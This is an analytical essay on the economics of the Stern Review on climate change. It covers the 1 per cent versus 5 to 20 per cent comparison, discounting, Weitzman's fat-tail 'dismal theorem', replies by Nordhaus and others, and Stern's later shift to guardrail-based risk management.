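The 1 per cent is the share of GDP that people would pay in a given year around mid-century. The 5 to 20 per cent is a balanced growth equivalent, which expresses losses that fall mostly after 2200 as a constant percentage loss starting now. Damage in 2060 would still be slight, so people then would not be choosing between losing 1 per cent and losing 5. The people who pay for emissions cuts get back less than they spend, and most of the gain goes to their distant descendants.

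The two numbers are comparable if the cost stays at 1 per cent of consumption forever, because a permanent loss of 1 per cent is its own balanced growth equivalent. Dietz and colleagues said they assumed this. Since a constant percentage loss of consumption has the same equivalent at any discount rate, the assumption also resolves an objection from Robert Mendelsohn, who argued in his article for the Cato Institute that Stern should have tripled the costs to match the way he discounted the damage.

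Tol and Yohe also objected that cutting emissions slows warming without preventing all of it, so the benefit must be smaller than the full cost of climate change. The team estimated that stabilising between 450 and 550 ppm would eliminate more than 90 per cent of the loss, which lowers the benefit from 5 per cent to about 4.5, and from 11 per cent to about 10. The correction is small partly because the damage in PAGE2002 is so low at around 3°C of warming, which 550 ppm could bring. If Baer was right about the ice sheets, much more damage would remain after stabilisation.

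Tol and Yohe's most serious objection concerned the time horizon. The Review counted damage to 2200 and beyond, but published costs only to 2050. In the models they cited, average costs kept rising after that, to 4.8 per cent of GDP in 2100 even with all gases included. These later costs matter because, at Stern's low discount rate, the years before 2050 carry only about 4 per cent of the total weight. If costs rose to 4.8 per cent by 2100 and then stayed there, they would be equivalent, on the Review's own discounting, to losing about 4.5 per cent of consumption now and forever. That would cancel the whole benefit in the lowest headline case and nearly half of it in the central one.

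Dietz and colleagues replied that the model results supported a figure of about 1 per cent until the end of the century, and that costs would quite probably fall sharply after that. They conceded that some projections for 2100 rise steeply while others fall. They also argued that costs are easier to escape than damage, because a government can change a policy it finds too expensive, but nobody can quickly remove the accumulated carbon dioxide from the air. The argument has some force, though a government that gave up halfway would also lose much of the benefit it had been paying for.

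### How far to cut

In June 2008 Stern doubled his estimate of the cost of tackling climate change to 2 per cent of GDP (Jowit and Wintour, 2008, *Cost of tackling global climate change has doubled, warns Stern*). He said that the climate was changing faster than he had thought and that emissions had to fall more sharply. He now wanted to keep concentrations below 500 ppm instead of 550. The estimate therefore doubled because the target was stricter, not because the old one had become more expensive to meet.

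Spending the extra 1 per cent of GDP so that concentrations settle at 500 ppm instead of 550 would cut the chance of eventually passing 4°C from 24 per cent to 11 per cent, according to estimates Stern used in a lecture published that year. The estimates came from the Hadley Centre, the British government's climate research institute. Whether that improvement is worth another 1 per cent of GDP is a separate question from whether the first 1 per cent was worth paying. A planner who sets δ at 1.5 per cent might well accept the first but not the second, because the lowest damage estimate is then 1.4 per cent, and avoiding nine-tenths of it would justify a total cost of 1 per cent but not 2.

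An invented example shows why totals cannot settle the matter. All the figures are percentages of consumption.

| Policy | Cost of cuts | Damage that remains | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Mild | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Strict | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Very strict | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Every policy in the table passes Stern's test, even the very strict one, which costs 5 and prevents 9 in damage. But going from medium to strict costs 1 more and prevents only 0.5 more, so a planner should stop at medium. Finding the stopping point requires comparing the cost of each further cut with the damage that cut prevents.

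Chapter 13 of the Review makes an argument of this kind using the social cost of carbon, the money value of the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. This depends on how much everyone else emits, because an extra tonne does more harm in a world already heading for extreme warming. The Review estimates it at about $85 a tonne under business as usual, $30 on a path to 550 ppm and $25 on a path to 450 ppm.

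On this reasoning, governments should make any cut that costs less than the damage it prevents. Under business as usual, many cuts cost far less than $85 a tonne, so the world should start with those. As it makes them, the remaining cuts become more expensive and each remaining tonne does less harm, until another cut costs as much as the damage it prevents. The team judged that this point lies between 450 and 550 ppm. According to Dietz and colleagues, getting below 450 ppm would have required emissions to peak by 2010 and then fall by 6 to 10 per cent a year, with owners scrapping equipment that still worked. For 550 ppm, emissions could peak around 2020 and then fall by 1 to 2.5 per cent a year.

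Chapter 13 also puts the net benefit of starting strong action immediately at about $2.5 trillion. This is a present value, and much of it is harm avoided in the distant future. The Treasury's press notice called it $2.5 trillion a year, which readers could easily mistake for extra income. The team may have simply multiplied $55 a tonne, the difference between $85 and $30, by 45 billion tonnes, roughly the world's yearly emissions of all greenhouse gases at the time. If so, the figure is generous, because it assumes the world could avoid a whole year's emissions for $30 a tonne.

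Tol and Yohe considered the Review's figure of $85 a tonne far too high, but argued that anyone who believed it should want a stricter target than Stern's. They read Anderson's figures as marginal costs that fell from about $98 a tonne of carbon dioxide in 2005 to $26 in 2050, while the damage from each tonne rose. Dietz and colleagues answered that these were average costs. The average can fall as wind turbines get cheaper, even while the last and hardest tonne to cut, perhaps from an aircraft, costs more than before.

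That answer is right about Anderson's figures, but it does not rebut the broader complaint. The team never searched for the path with the greatest welfare, so its range of 450 to 550 ppm was a judgement that drew on many models. Neither side could show from the Review's figures which end of the range was better.

Dietz and Stern carried out such a search several years later. They altered Nordhaus's model so that warming could slow economic growth and very high temperatures did much more damage. IEMA's *Another Stern warning on carbon price* reports that this produced a price of $32 to $103 per tonne of carbon, rising to between $82 and $260 by 2035. The top of each range is more than three times the bottom, which suggests that economists can set a target only loosely even when they ask the marginal question directly.

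### Why the comparison was easy to use

Despite these difficulties, "1 per cent against 5 to 20" became the best-known result of the Review. Both figures are percentages of the economy, so a minister can compare them without knowing what a balanced growth equivalent is. The 1 per cent also resembles the insurance premium that most people already pay on their homes, and it is small beside ordinary growth. An economy that grows by 2.5 per cent a year and loses 1 per cent of its output reaches any given size about five months later than it otherwise would.

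The comparison was also an answer to the claim that the world could not afford to cut emissions. The New Statesman called 1 per cent of GDP "a tiny price to pay" and thought Stern had demolished the last argument for inaction. In its press notice, the Treasury described tackling climate change as a "pro-growth strategy", an argument that a finance ministry could make more comfortably than an appeal to the welfare of people in 2200.

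The comparison was simple because it left out the ranges. Tol and Yohe calculated that the Review's full range of costs and damages allowed a ratio of benefits to costs anywhere from 0.09 to infinity. The low figure combines the highest cost with nearly the lowest damage, which is an unlikely pair. Still, a ratio of "between 5 and 20" implies far more confidence than the estimates could support. Tol and Yohe also favoured starting at once, on the simpler ground that once a government accepts some limit on warming, postponing all the emissions cuts cannot be the cheapest way to meet it.

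### What cutting emissions has cost since

The cost of low-carbon technology has fallen much faster than most forecasters expected in 2006. The International Renewable Energy Agency calculates that between 2010 and 2024 the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90 per cent, and from new onshore wind farms by about 70 per cent. Battery packs have also become more than 90 per cent cheaper since 2010, according to the research firm BloombergNEF.

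Stern's team was optimistic about solar power but still underestimated its growth. Dietz and colleagues wrote in 2007 that the world had 4 gigawatts of solar capacity, and quoted forecasts that the market would grow by 20 to 30 per cent a year for the next few years. Even sustained growth of 30 per cent a year would have brought capacity to less than 600 gigawatts by the end of 2025, when it was actually over 2,000.

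British estimates of the cost of cutting emissions have fallen too. In 2008 the Climate Change Committee, the government's official adviser on emissions targets, expected an 80 per cent cut to cost 1 to 2 per cent of GDP in 2050. In February 2025 it estimated that reaching net zero by 2050, a much harder target, would cost an average of about 0.2 per cent of GDP a year, or some £4 billion. The country would invest an extra £26 billion a year on average and save about £22 billion a year in running costs, because electric cars and heat pumps need much less energy than the engines and boilers they replace.

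These savings are still a forecast, and they depend on electricity getting cheaper. The price in the government's January 2026 auction for new offshore wind farms in England and Wales was about £91 per megawatt-hour, up from about £82 in the previous round, because interest rates and equipment costs had risen.

Nobody can check Stern's 1 per cent directly, because governments never adopted the early, worldwide policy that it assumed. The world now spends about $2 trillion a year on clean energy, but that figure isn't comparable. It is gross investment, much of which replaces spending on fossil fuels, whereas Stern's figure was the extra cost after subtracting such savings. For electricity and cars, the evidence now favours the lower half of his range, and the models whose average cost approached 5 per cent of GDP by 2100 look too pessimistic. But low-carbon steel, cement and long-distance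 flights still cost considerably more than the ordinary kind, and a target as strict as net zero requires governments to deal with them as well.

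## Weitzman's verdict that the Review was right for the wrong reasons

Most critics who disliked the Review's discount rate also disliked its advice, but Weitzman judged the two separately. In his 2007 review, he rejected the calculation in Chapter 6 but thought Stern's call for strong action might still prove correct as insurance against a small chance of ruin. He considered this a better argument, which the Review hinted at but never worked out formally. In his closing section, "Getting it Right for the Wrong Reasons?", he wrote that history would judge whether Stern was right at all.

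### The two-period sum

To show how much the answer depends on the discount rate, Weitzman reduced the problem to whether society should spend 1 per cent of GDP today to avoid losing 5 per cent of GDP in a hundred years.

Call today's GDP 1, so that the cost is 0.01. If the economy grows at rate g, GDP in a century is e^(100g), and the loss avoided is 0.05 × e^(100g). Discounting at rate r multiplies that by e^(−100r). Dividing the benefit by the cost gives

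benefit ÷ cost = 5 × e^(100(g − r))

Growth raises the ratio because a bigger economy has more to lose, and discounting lowers it, so only the gap between the discount rate r and the growth rate g matters. By the Ramsey equation, r − g equals δ + (η − 1)g. When η is 1, the second term is zero whatever the growth rate. The Review's values therefore give a gap of 0.1 per cent a year and a ratio of 5 × e^(−0.1), or 4.5.

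For the opposing case, Weitzman set δ at 2 per cent, g at 2 per cent and η at 2, a "trio of twos" that he guessed most economists would find reasonable. The discount rate is then 6 per cent, and the gap between it and growth is 4 per cent. The ratio is 5 × e^(−4), so every pound spent on the climate buys roughly 9p of benefit. At those values the spending would break even only if it prevented a loss of about 55 per cent of GDP.

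Weitzman's calculation favours the Review more than it appears to. In the case behind the 5 per cent figure, PAGE2002 projected a loss of only 0.9 per cent in 2100 and 5.3 per cent in 2200. A 0.9 per cent loss a century away gives a benefit-cost ratio of 0.8, so early action fails the test even with Stern's values. A 5.3 per cent loss two centuries away gives a ratio of 4.3 with Stern's values and 0.002 with the trio of twos. Weitzman's "future" has to represent everything that happens later, and placing it a century further away makes the disagreement much wider.

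### Doubts about the critics' rate

Weitzman did not conclude that 6 per cent was the right discount rate. Suppose 1.4 and 6 per cent are equally likely to be correct. The effective rate over a century is then about 2 per cent, rather than the midpoint of 3.7, because the quantity to average is the present value of a future pound, and nearly all of that average comes from the low rate. In the two-period sum, the two benefit-cost ratios average 2.3 if they are equally likely, and the spending still passes if Stern's values have only a one-in-five chance of being correct.

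This treats a dispute about ethics as though it were uncertainty about a fact. An economist convinced that δ should be 2 per cent has no reason to give Stern's value any weight, but few people who have followed the argument can be that sure.

Market evidence also helped the critics less than they supposed. They were telling Stern to choose values consistent with market behaviour, but no sensible values could make standard theory fit that behaviour. Shares had returned about 7 per cent a year and short-term government bills about 1 per cent. With the trio of twos, and growth that varies by 2 percentage points from year to year, the theory predicts a return of 5.9 per cent on the safe asset and an extra 0.1 per cent on shares. To match the observed returns, Weitzman had to set δ at 151 per cent a year and η at 150.

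Weitzman was less interested in the puzzle than in the possibility that people accept a 1 per cent return on safe assets because they fear rare disasters that have not yet shown up in the records. He thought climate economists should take the same fear seriously.

### How unknown odds fatten a tail

Weitzman's positive argument starts from the value today of one extra unit of consumption that is certain to arrive in the future. That value depends on how badly people will need the extra unit, averaged over the possible futures.

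Suppose first that growth follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a known average and spread. Very bad outcomes are possible, but their probability falls so quickly that they add little to the average across outcomes. If growth averages 2 per cent with a spread of 2 percentage points, and η is 2, a sure unit one period ahead is worth about 0.96 of a unit now, before any pure time preference.

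Now suppose economists don't know the spread and have to estimate it from a limited record. Their best estimate may still be 2 points, but the true figure could be 3, or just conceivably 10. To account for this uncertainty, they have to average over bell curves of all those widths. The result is a Student-t distribution, which looks almost exactly like the original bell curve in the middle but has much fatter tails, because nearly all the probability far from the middle comes from the few wide curves.

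A hypothetical example shows how much uncertainty about the spread can matter. Under a bell curve with a known spread, an outcome five standard deviations below average has a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the true spread is three times as large, the chance of that outcome rises to about 1 in 2,000.

The Student-t tail also makes the expected value of a sure unit of future consumption infinite. With η at 2, each halving of consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable. The expected value is the sum of these values, each weighted by its probability. Under the bell curve, the probability of each further halving eventually falls by far more than a factor of four, so the sum is finite. Under the Student-t, it eventually falls by less than a factor of four, so the sum grows without limit. More data makes the tail thinner, but the expected value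 stays infinite with any finite amount of data.

Weitzman formalized the result in a 2009 paper and called it the dismal theorem. It holds for many starting distributions besides the normal, and for any society that remains averse to risk as it nears destitution. The unknown spread represents quantities such as climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed why ordinary evidence leaves much uncertain about the chance of extreme warming. He compared two probability curves for climate sensitivity, both with a median of 3°C and a 15 per cent chance of exceeding 4.5°C. One has a normal tail and the other a Pareto tail, the standard example of a fat tail.

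| Climate sensitivity of at least | Normal tail | Pareto tail |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 2% | 6% |
| 10°C | 1 in 1.4 million | 1.4% |
| 12°C | 1 in 3 billion | 0.8% |

On the Pareto curve, letting greenhouse gases settle at 700 ppm CO2e instead of 500 raises the chance of eventually warming by 10°C from 0.8 to 3.2 per cent. The purpose of the insurance is to lower that chance. In his 2007 review, Weitzman accepted that for milder warming people could often do better by investing elsewhere and paying for sea walls and air conditioning. But he found it hard to imagine any investment that could make up for the damage that warming of more than 6°C would do to the natural world.

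### The "back door" and the advice to go slowly

Weitzman thought this fear of ruin motivated the Review, but that its model could not represent it. In his reading, the fear instead influenced the choice of δ and η, which made future damage look large "through the back door of conventional economic analysis". He would have preferred the Review to argue openly about the tail. He also complained that it was inconsistent about η, because its concern for the poor and aversion to risk call for a high η, while its low discount rate calls for a low one.

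The complaint about η is fair. It is harder to believe the suggestion, which Weitzman attributed to "an uncharitable critic", that the team reverse-engineered its numbers. Stern's argument for a low δ goes back to Ramsey and does not depend on the prospect of a climate catastrophe. A team working backwards from a large answer would also be unlikely to leave its "high+" run out of the headline range.

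Although Weitzman put an infinite value on safety, in 2007 he recommended a middle course with shallower cuts than Stern wanted. Governments would raise their emissions cuts steadily over the next decade or two, as in the mainstream models. Meanwhile they would fund serious research into the worst outcomes, including the best available sensors to detect a collapsing ice sheet or runaway warming, and study emergency measures such as spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If the danger then looked bad enough, they could declare "all-out war" on emissions in ten or twenty years.

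That plan works only if the warning comes in time. Weitzman admitted that detection could prove impossible, too expensive or too late, in which case governments should stop stalling and cut emissions drastically. He regarded this as an open empirical question that Stern had prejudged. But in the same paper he stressed how long temperatures keep rising after emissions stop, which is a reason to doubt that a warning would leave time to act. He favoured more caution in his later papers. In 2009 he called for a "relatively more cautious approach" to emissions, without saying how much more, and continued to press for research into emergency cooling.

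### The reply from Stern's team

Dietz and colleagues chose the title *Right for the Right Reasons* to answer him. They welcomed much of what he wrote about risk but objected that he had left out ethics. The worst dangers lie far in the future, so a planner who cares little about people born later has little reason to insure them against those dangers. When Dietz and colleagues tested the critics' values, allowing for risk raised the estimated loss only to 1.1 per cent.

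They also tried to show what the trio of twos would mean in practice. With δ at 2 per cent, a person born in 1972 counts twice as much as one born in 2007. With η at 2, taking a dollar from one person and giving it to someone a fifth as rich is an improvement even if 95 cents are lost in the transfer. They doubted that many people would accept either implication.

Their most useful reply was a compromise. Dasgupta had wanted a higher η and Weitzman more attention to danger, so they raised η and the damage exponent together. The figures are mean losses, as a percentage of consumption, in the baseline climate:

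| Damage exponent | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.4 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| 2.5 | 16.5 | 10.0 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 |

With η at 1.5 and the exponent at 2.5, the loss is 10 per cent, close to the Review's central estimate. A planner can therefore reach Stern's answer with a more conventional η by assuming that extreme warming would do more damage. But all nine estimates use a δ near zero, so they don't show that someone who rejects that part of Stern's ethics would reach the same answer.

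The 1.1 per cent figure does not refute Weitzman either. It comes from PAGE2002, which limits the size of the catastrophe by design, so the runs contain nothing like the tail he had in mind. The team had a stronger argument against delay. Greenhouse gases were rising by 2.5 ppm a year, and faster each year, so waiting 25 years would probably take them past 500 ppm and make it almost impossible to stabilise them at 550 ppm. Further research might also make scientists less certain, as they discovered what their models had missed.

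### When tails matter

Nordhaus asked how often Weitzman's dismal theorem would apply. In a discussion draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), he used the example of a building code for an earthquake zone. Planners who prepare for the worst earthquake in a hundred years might ban building within 100 metres of a fault. They then work out the safe distance for the worst earthquake in a thousand years, and in ten thousand. If the distance barely changes, the tail is irrelevant. If it grows but levels off, the tail matters but ordinary analysis still works, a case he called weak tail dominance. If it keeps growing without limit, no best policy exists. This is strong tail dominance, the only one of the three cases that corresponds to the dismal theorem.

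In a simplified version of the theorem, Nordhaus found that a fat tail makes the expected value of an extra unit infinite only if η exceeds one plus the Pareto parameter, which is lower when the tail is fatter. To estimate the parameter, he collected records of output per head for 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Disasters were common, with output falling by at least 15 per cent within a decade in 11 per cent of cases and more than halving in 1.1 per cent. The parameter was about 4.2 for all the disasters and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70 per cent. He took 3 as a round figure and concluded that η would have to be at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

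The draft seems to set that threshold one point too high. Its formula defines the parameter by the height of the probability curve, while the estimates measure the chance of falling below a given level, and the two definitions give values that differ by one. Under the definition used for the estimates, η has to exceed only 3, or about 2.4 for the very worst disasters. Weitzman's usual value of 2 is still too low, but not by much. National collapses since 1950 are also a doubtful guide to a planet 10°C hotter, because those countries could trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it.

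Nordhaus also disputed Weitzman's temperature estimates. In his 2009 paper, Weitzman averaged the upper limits from 22 studies of climate sensitivity, then allowed for methane and carbon escaping from warmed soils. He estimated a 5 per cent chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C, and called the figures "unbelievably crude". Nordhaus pointed out that averaging upper limits gives a small, imprecise study as much weight as a large, precise one, and that the evidence should be combined before calculating an upper limit. He argued from 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core records that sensitivity could not be much above 12°C. The IPCC's 2021 report judged it very likely that sensitivity lies between 2 and 5°C. Weitzman's Pareto curve gives an 11 per cent chance of exceeding 5°C, about twice what that range allows.

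Weitzman's answer to any ceiling on temperature was that nobody knows the harm at 10 or 12°C either. This is a good answer, but it makes the argument depend more on the damage estimates and less on climate science, as Weitzman conceded in 2011. With the damage curve in Nordhaus's model, 10°C of warming two centuries from now costs 19 per cent of output, which leaves the world 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. Fat-tailed temperatures have no "bite" with damage that mild. In 2009 he had preferred a steeper, exponential curve, but with the same coefficient that curve still gives a loss of only 21 per cent at 10°C.

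Nordhaus also raised an objection that deserves more attention. Weitzman's theorem describes how bad outcomes might get but does not include the effects of policy. If nothing people can do would prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes should not affect the decision, however much they dominate the average. The case for cutting emissions therefore depends on how much cutting them reduces the probability of the worst outcomes. Weitzman's figures for 500 and 700 ppm suggest that cuts reduce it considerably.

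The published version, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2011), concludes that tail events need careful analysis, but that no universal rule determines when economists should weigh costs against benefits.

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, accepted that the tails are probably fat but disputed the theorem's other assumption, that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as people approach destitution. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, he observed that the theorem, taken literally, implies that society should be willing to give up close to 100 per cent of GDP to cut emissions. He thought an unlimited value made little sense. Once the value has some upper limit, the infinity disappears, and a thin tail can even justify more spending than a fat one. This can happen with Weitzman's own figures. At 800 ppm,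 his normal curve gives a 42 per cent chance of at least 5°C of warming and his Pareto curve only 38 per cent, so the thin-tailed curve implies the greater danger if 5°C is already about as bad as things can get.

These objections don't apply to the milder claim that unlikely outcomes make up much of the expected harm. The Australian economist John Quiggin defended that claim in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* (2018). He noted that the IPCC calls an outcome "extremely unlikely" if its chance is below 5 per cent, a label that would also fit most of the risks people insure against, such as a car crash or an early death in any given year. He attributed around half of the expected welfare loss from climate change, or even more, to extremely unlikely outcomes. In Nordhaus's terms, that would be weak tail dominance, and a planner can act on it without having to deal with infinite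 values.

### Whether insurance escapes discounting

Weitzman suggested in 2009 that the debate about discounting might be secondary to the one about catastrophe. His own model makes that doubtful. To get a finite answer, he had to impose a lower limit on consumption, which he called "ad hoc", below which society in effect dies. He tied this floor to the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay to reduce their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. That value is roughly 100 times a year's consumption for an individual and should be much higher for civilisation, for which he tried 1,000. With η at 2, the floor as a share of present consumption is 1/(multiple + 1), so a multiple of 100 puts it at about 1 per cent and 1,000 at about 0.1 per cent.

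In Weitzman's example, which leaves out discounting, a multiple of 1,000 means society would give up 83 per cent of its consumption to remove a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. The table extends his example to a catastrophe 200 years away, for three multiples and several values of δ. Each entry is the share of present consumption worth giving up, assuming the present and future periods are equally long.

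| Value of survival, as a multiple of consumption | No discounting | δ = 0.1% | δ = 1.5% | δ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 29% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 80% | 20% | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 98% | 71% | 11% |

The ηg term, which accounts for much of the discounting in Nordhaus's work, does drop out of this argument. If people in 200 years are ten times as rich, the entries hardly change, because a catastrophe would take their lives, and with η at 2 the extra wealth adds almost nothing to the value of those lives.

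But the answer still depends heavily on δ. In the middle row, raising it from 0.1 to 3 per cent cuts the payment from 80 per cent of consumption to just over 1 per cent. Raising the value of survival could restore the old answer, and nobody has evidence on what that value should be. Weitzman noted that for any fixed floor, a disaster far enough in the future has negligible weight, but that a low enough floor makes it outweigh everything else, whatever the value of δ. He called this result a nightmare for anyone trying to put numbers on climate policy.

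The ocean's thermal inertia makes the problem worse. Yoram Bauman, an economist, and Gerard Roe, a climate scientist, stressed this inertia in an abstract posted as Stand-Up Economist's *Climate change fat tails my paper with Gerard Roe*. If the climate proves extremely sensitive, the oceans take a very long time to warm fully, so the most extreme temperatures arrive last. Discounting at δ therefore shrinks the outcomes that drive Weitzman's result more than any others.

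Weitzman's calculation is no more secure than the one he criticised. Stern's conclusion rested on a contested δ, whereas Weitzman's rests on a contested floor and, unless that floor is very low, on a fairly low δ as well. His framing of the problem is still an improvement, because it directs research towards the outcomes that matter most and makes the judgement about catastrophe explicit.

The argument also cannot be applied to every frightening possibility, because society cannot spend most of its income on each one. Weitzman listed half a dozen risks that might be comparable with climate change, among them pandemics, asteroids, biotechnology and "runaway computer systems", and Nordhaus's draft mentions "robotic enslavement". Weitzman therefore asked how much is already known about each tail. Astronomers can track asteroids and count old craters, and countless genetic changes have already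 undergone natural selection, so he thought an asteroid strike or a disaster from modified crops much less likely than a climate catastrophe. He could find no similar precedent that would put a limit on the danger from a rapid rise in greenhouse gases on the present scale.

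## Stern's move from cost-benefit modelling to managing risk

Weitzman thought the Review made a good argument about insurance but obscured it with a poor calculation. In *Why economic analysis supports strong action on climate change*, Dietz and Stern (2008) answered that the case had always rested first on the severity of the risks and second on ethics. Over the next twenty years, Stern relied less and less on models like the one in Chapter 6, while his advice to governments became stricter. By 2026 he thought that a percentage of GDP could not describe the worst of the danger.

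### Choosing the ceiling before the price

Stern's team had played down its modelling early on. A technical annex to the Review said that readers should not focus first on formal models, although the Review's best-known figures came mostly from one such model.

In January 2008 Stern gave the Ely Lecture to the American Economic Association and set out the argument in a different order. Governments would first choose a ceiling for the concentration of greenhouse gases by looking at the danger at each level and the rough cost of staying below it. The ceiling determines how fast emissions have to fall, and the carbon price is then set to make them fall that fast. He wanted a ceiling below 550 ppm CO2e, "arguably substantially below", and a price of at least about $30 a tonne of carbon dioxide in the years to 2030.

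Economists more often start with the carbon price, setting it equal to the social cost of carbon and accepting the concentration that results. Stern objected that any estimate of that cost depends heavily on ethical values and on guesses about the distant future. If the estimate is too low, greenhouse gases build up to levels where damage rises steeply and much of it is irreversible. If it is too high, the government wastes money but can lower the price later.

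Stern compared climate models with the large simulations that economists use to study trade. The trade simulations have firmer foundations, yet few economists would base a trade policy mainly on one. He still wanted to use climate models to estimate damage roughly and, above all, to make the logic of an argument clear.

### Where the models lose risk

By 2013 Stern thought the models were biased as well as unreliable. In *The Structure of Economic Modeling of the Potential Impacts of Climate Change*, Stern (2013) tried to explain why scientists' descriptions of a world 4°C warmer were so much more alarming than economists' estimates of its cost. He argued that risk is left out at three successive stages.

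Most climate models left out processes that scientists could not yet represent well, such as the release of methane from thawing permafrost. The climate scientist Brian Hoskins described their output as "the climate we get if we are very lucky". When researchers then use these results to estimate the effects on people, they tend to study what they can measure. If farming makes up 15 per cent of India's GDP, for example, losing a fifth of the harvest costs only 3 per cent of GDP. That figure leaves out a disrupted monsoon, flooding as the Himalayan snows melt, and everyone who would have to move.

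Finally, most economic models assume that warming reduces output in a given year but leaves land, buildings and the causes of growth intact. In a standard version of Nordhaus's model, 19°C of warming might only halve output. If the economy would otherwise have grown by 2 per cent a year for a century, people would still be 3.6 times as rich as they are now. Yet according to research that Stern cites, at 11 or 12°C of warming most places where people now live would at times be too hot and humid for the human body to cool itself. Nordhaus told Stern that he did not think the evidence allowed reliable estimates above 3°C, and called the figures beyond that placeholders.

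Stern conceded that the Review's own modelling had probably understated the risks for similar reasons. In the modelling's worst case, more than 8°C of warming by 2200 reduced GDP by about 35 per cent, in a world many times richer than today's.

Leaving effects out of a model makes its estimate too low only if those effects are mostly harmful. This is fair to assume of thawing permafrost, but less so of human behaviour, since people may adapt better than they do in a model that holds their vulnerability constant. Stern's objection about growth is the strongest of the three because it doesn't depend on unknowns about the climate. A model that assumes growth will continue whatever happens cannot produce a future in which people are poorer than today, unless the damage in a single year is enormous.

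Stern also disagreed with Weitzman about whether the danger lay mainly in the tail of the distribution, where warming is extreme but unlikely. Studies at the time put the chance of eventually reaching 4°C on then-current emissions at roughly 20 to 60 per cent, so Stern thought that describing the danger as a tail risk made it sound remote. Forecasts of warming are lower now, so 4°C looks more like a tail risk again, but serious harm may still be likely if it begins at lower temperatures than Stern thought in 2013.

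Stern also doubted that GDP was the right measure. China's recorded GDP fell by 4 to 5 per cent a year during the famine of 1958 to 1962, while 20 to 30 million people died. He preferred to report deaths, displacement and the loss of ecosystems separately, because converting them into money would conceal hard ethical choices. Stern (2016) published this criticism in *Nature* as *Current climate models are grossly misleading* and asked researchers in other disciplines to help.

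### The guardrail approach

In 2017 a commission led by Stern and Joseph Stiglitz asked what carbon price would be consistent with the Paris Agreement, in which governments had promised to keep warming well below 2°C. It recommended at least $40 to $80 a tonne of carbon dioxide by 2020 and $50 to $100 by 2030, alongside other policies. Because the commission worked backwards from the temperature limit, it didn't need to estimate the damage from warming.

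Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor (2021), in *The Economics of Immense Risk, Urgent Action and Radical Change*, called this the "guardrail" approach and defended it on theoretical grounds. They had two main objections to maximising expected utility. The first, from Weitzman, is that with fat tails, expected welfare can be minus infinity on many different paths, so a planner cannot rank them. The second is that nobody can list all the possible outcomes of severe warming, let alone assign each a probability. They proposed that governments first rule out every path with an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, then compare the rest.

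Let S be the concentration at which greenhouse gases settle, C(S) the cost of holding them there, and D(S) the expected damage that remains. In cost-benefit analysis, the best S is the one that minimises the total, C(S) + D(S). At that point, avoiding one more tonne of emissions costs as much as the damage it prevents.

With a guardrail, a government instead names a dangerous outcome, such as warming above some temperature T*, and the highest probability p of that outcome that it will accept. It then solves a different problem:

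minimise C(S), subject to P(warming > T*) ≤ p

The damage D(S) does not appear. Stern and Stiglitz used a simpler version, in which the limit is a maximum temperature or concentration.

The table below applies both methods to the same case. The probabilities are Hadley Centre figures from Stern's 2008 lecture. The costs for 550 and 500 ppm, 1 and 2 per cent of GDP, are the figures Stern had given by mid-2008, and the other costs are invented. The last two columns add the cost of the cuts to the expected damage. The damage is calculated on the assumption that passing 5°C is as bad as losing either 20 or 50 per cent of consumption, after any discounting, and that warming below 5°C does no harm.

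| Concentration (ppm CO2e) | Chance of passing 5°C (%) | Cost of cuts (%) | Total if passing 5°C costs 20% | Total if passing 5°C costs 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 47 | 0 | 9.4 | 23.5 |
| 650 | 24 | 0.3 | 5.1 | 12.3 |
| 550 | 7 | 1 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| 500 | 3 | 2 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 450 | 1 | 4 | 4.2 | 4.5 |

A planner using cost-benefit analysis has to decide how much damage 5°C of warming would do. If the damage would be 20 per cent, the best target is 550 ppm, because tightening it to 500 ppm costs 1 point more and prevents only 0.8 points of damage. If the damage would be 50 per cent, the same step prevents 2 points and is worth taking.

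A government with a guardrail can ignore the last two columns. If it will accept at most a 5 per cent chance of passing 5°C, only 500 and 450 ppm qualify. The government chooses 500 ppm, the cheaper of the two, and sets the carbon price high enough to bring about the most expensive emissions cut needed to meet that target.

### From insurance to investment

In *The Stern Review: 20 years on*, published in Prospect on 30 October 2026, Stern wrote that tipping points such as the collapse of the Amazon forest might come at 2 to 2.5°C of warming, rather than the 3.5 or 4°C scientists had expected in 2006. These tipping points could trigger one another, force billions of people to move and reverse economic growth. For events this catastrophic, he wrote, "attaching a number such as the percentage loss of GDP seems spurious".

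Stern also recalled that in 2006 he and his colleagues had spoken of cutting global emissions by 80 per cent between 1990 and 2050, whereas the goal is now net zero. His target has tightened by more than the article suggests, because in the 2008 lecture he asked for global cuts of at least 30 per cent by 2050, and probably about 50.

The larger change is in how Stern describes the cost of cutting emissions. In 2006 he likened it to an insurance premium of 1 per cent of GDP. By the tenth anniversary he was calling climate action an "attractive growth story", according to BusinessGreen's *Costs of climate inaction now even higher than a decade ago*. Stern (2025), in *The growth story of the 21st century*, rejects the idea that countries must choose between climate action and development. LSE, where he teaches, says the book argues that such action could raise productivity and bring decades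 of prosperity. The boldest version of the claim is the headline of a 2026 Bloomberg article, *This Century's Growth Story Is Climate Action More Than AI, Stern Says*.

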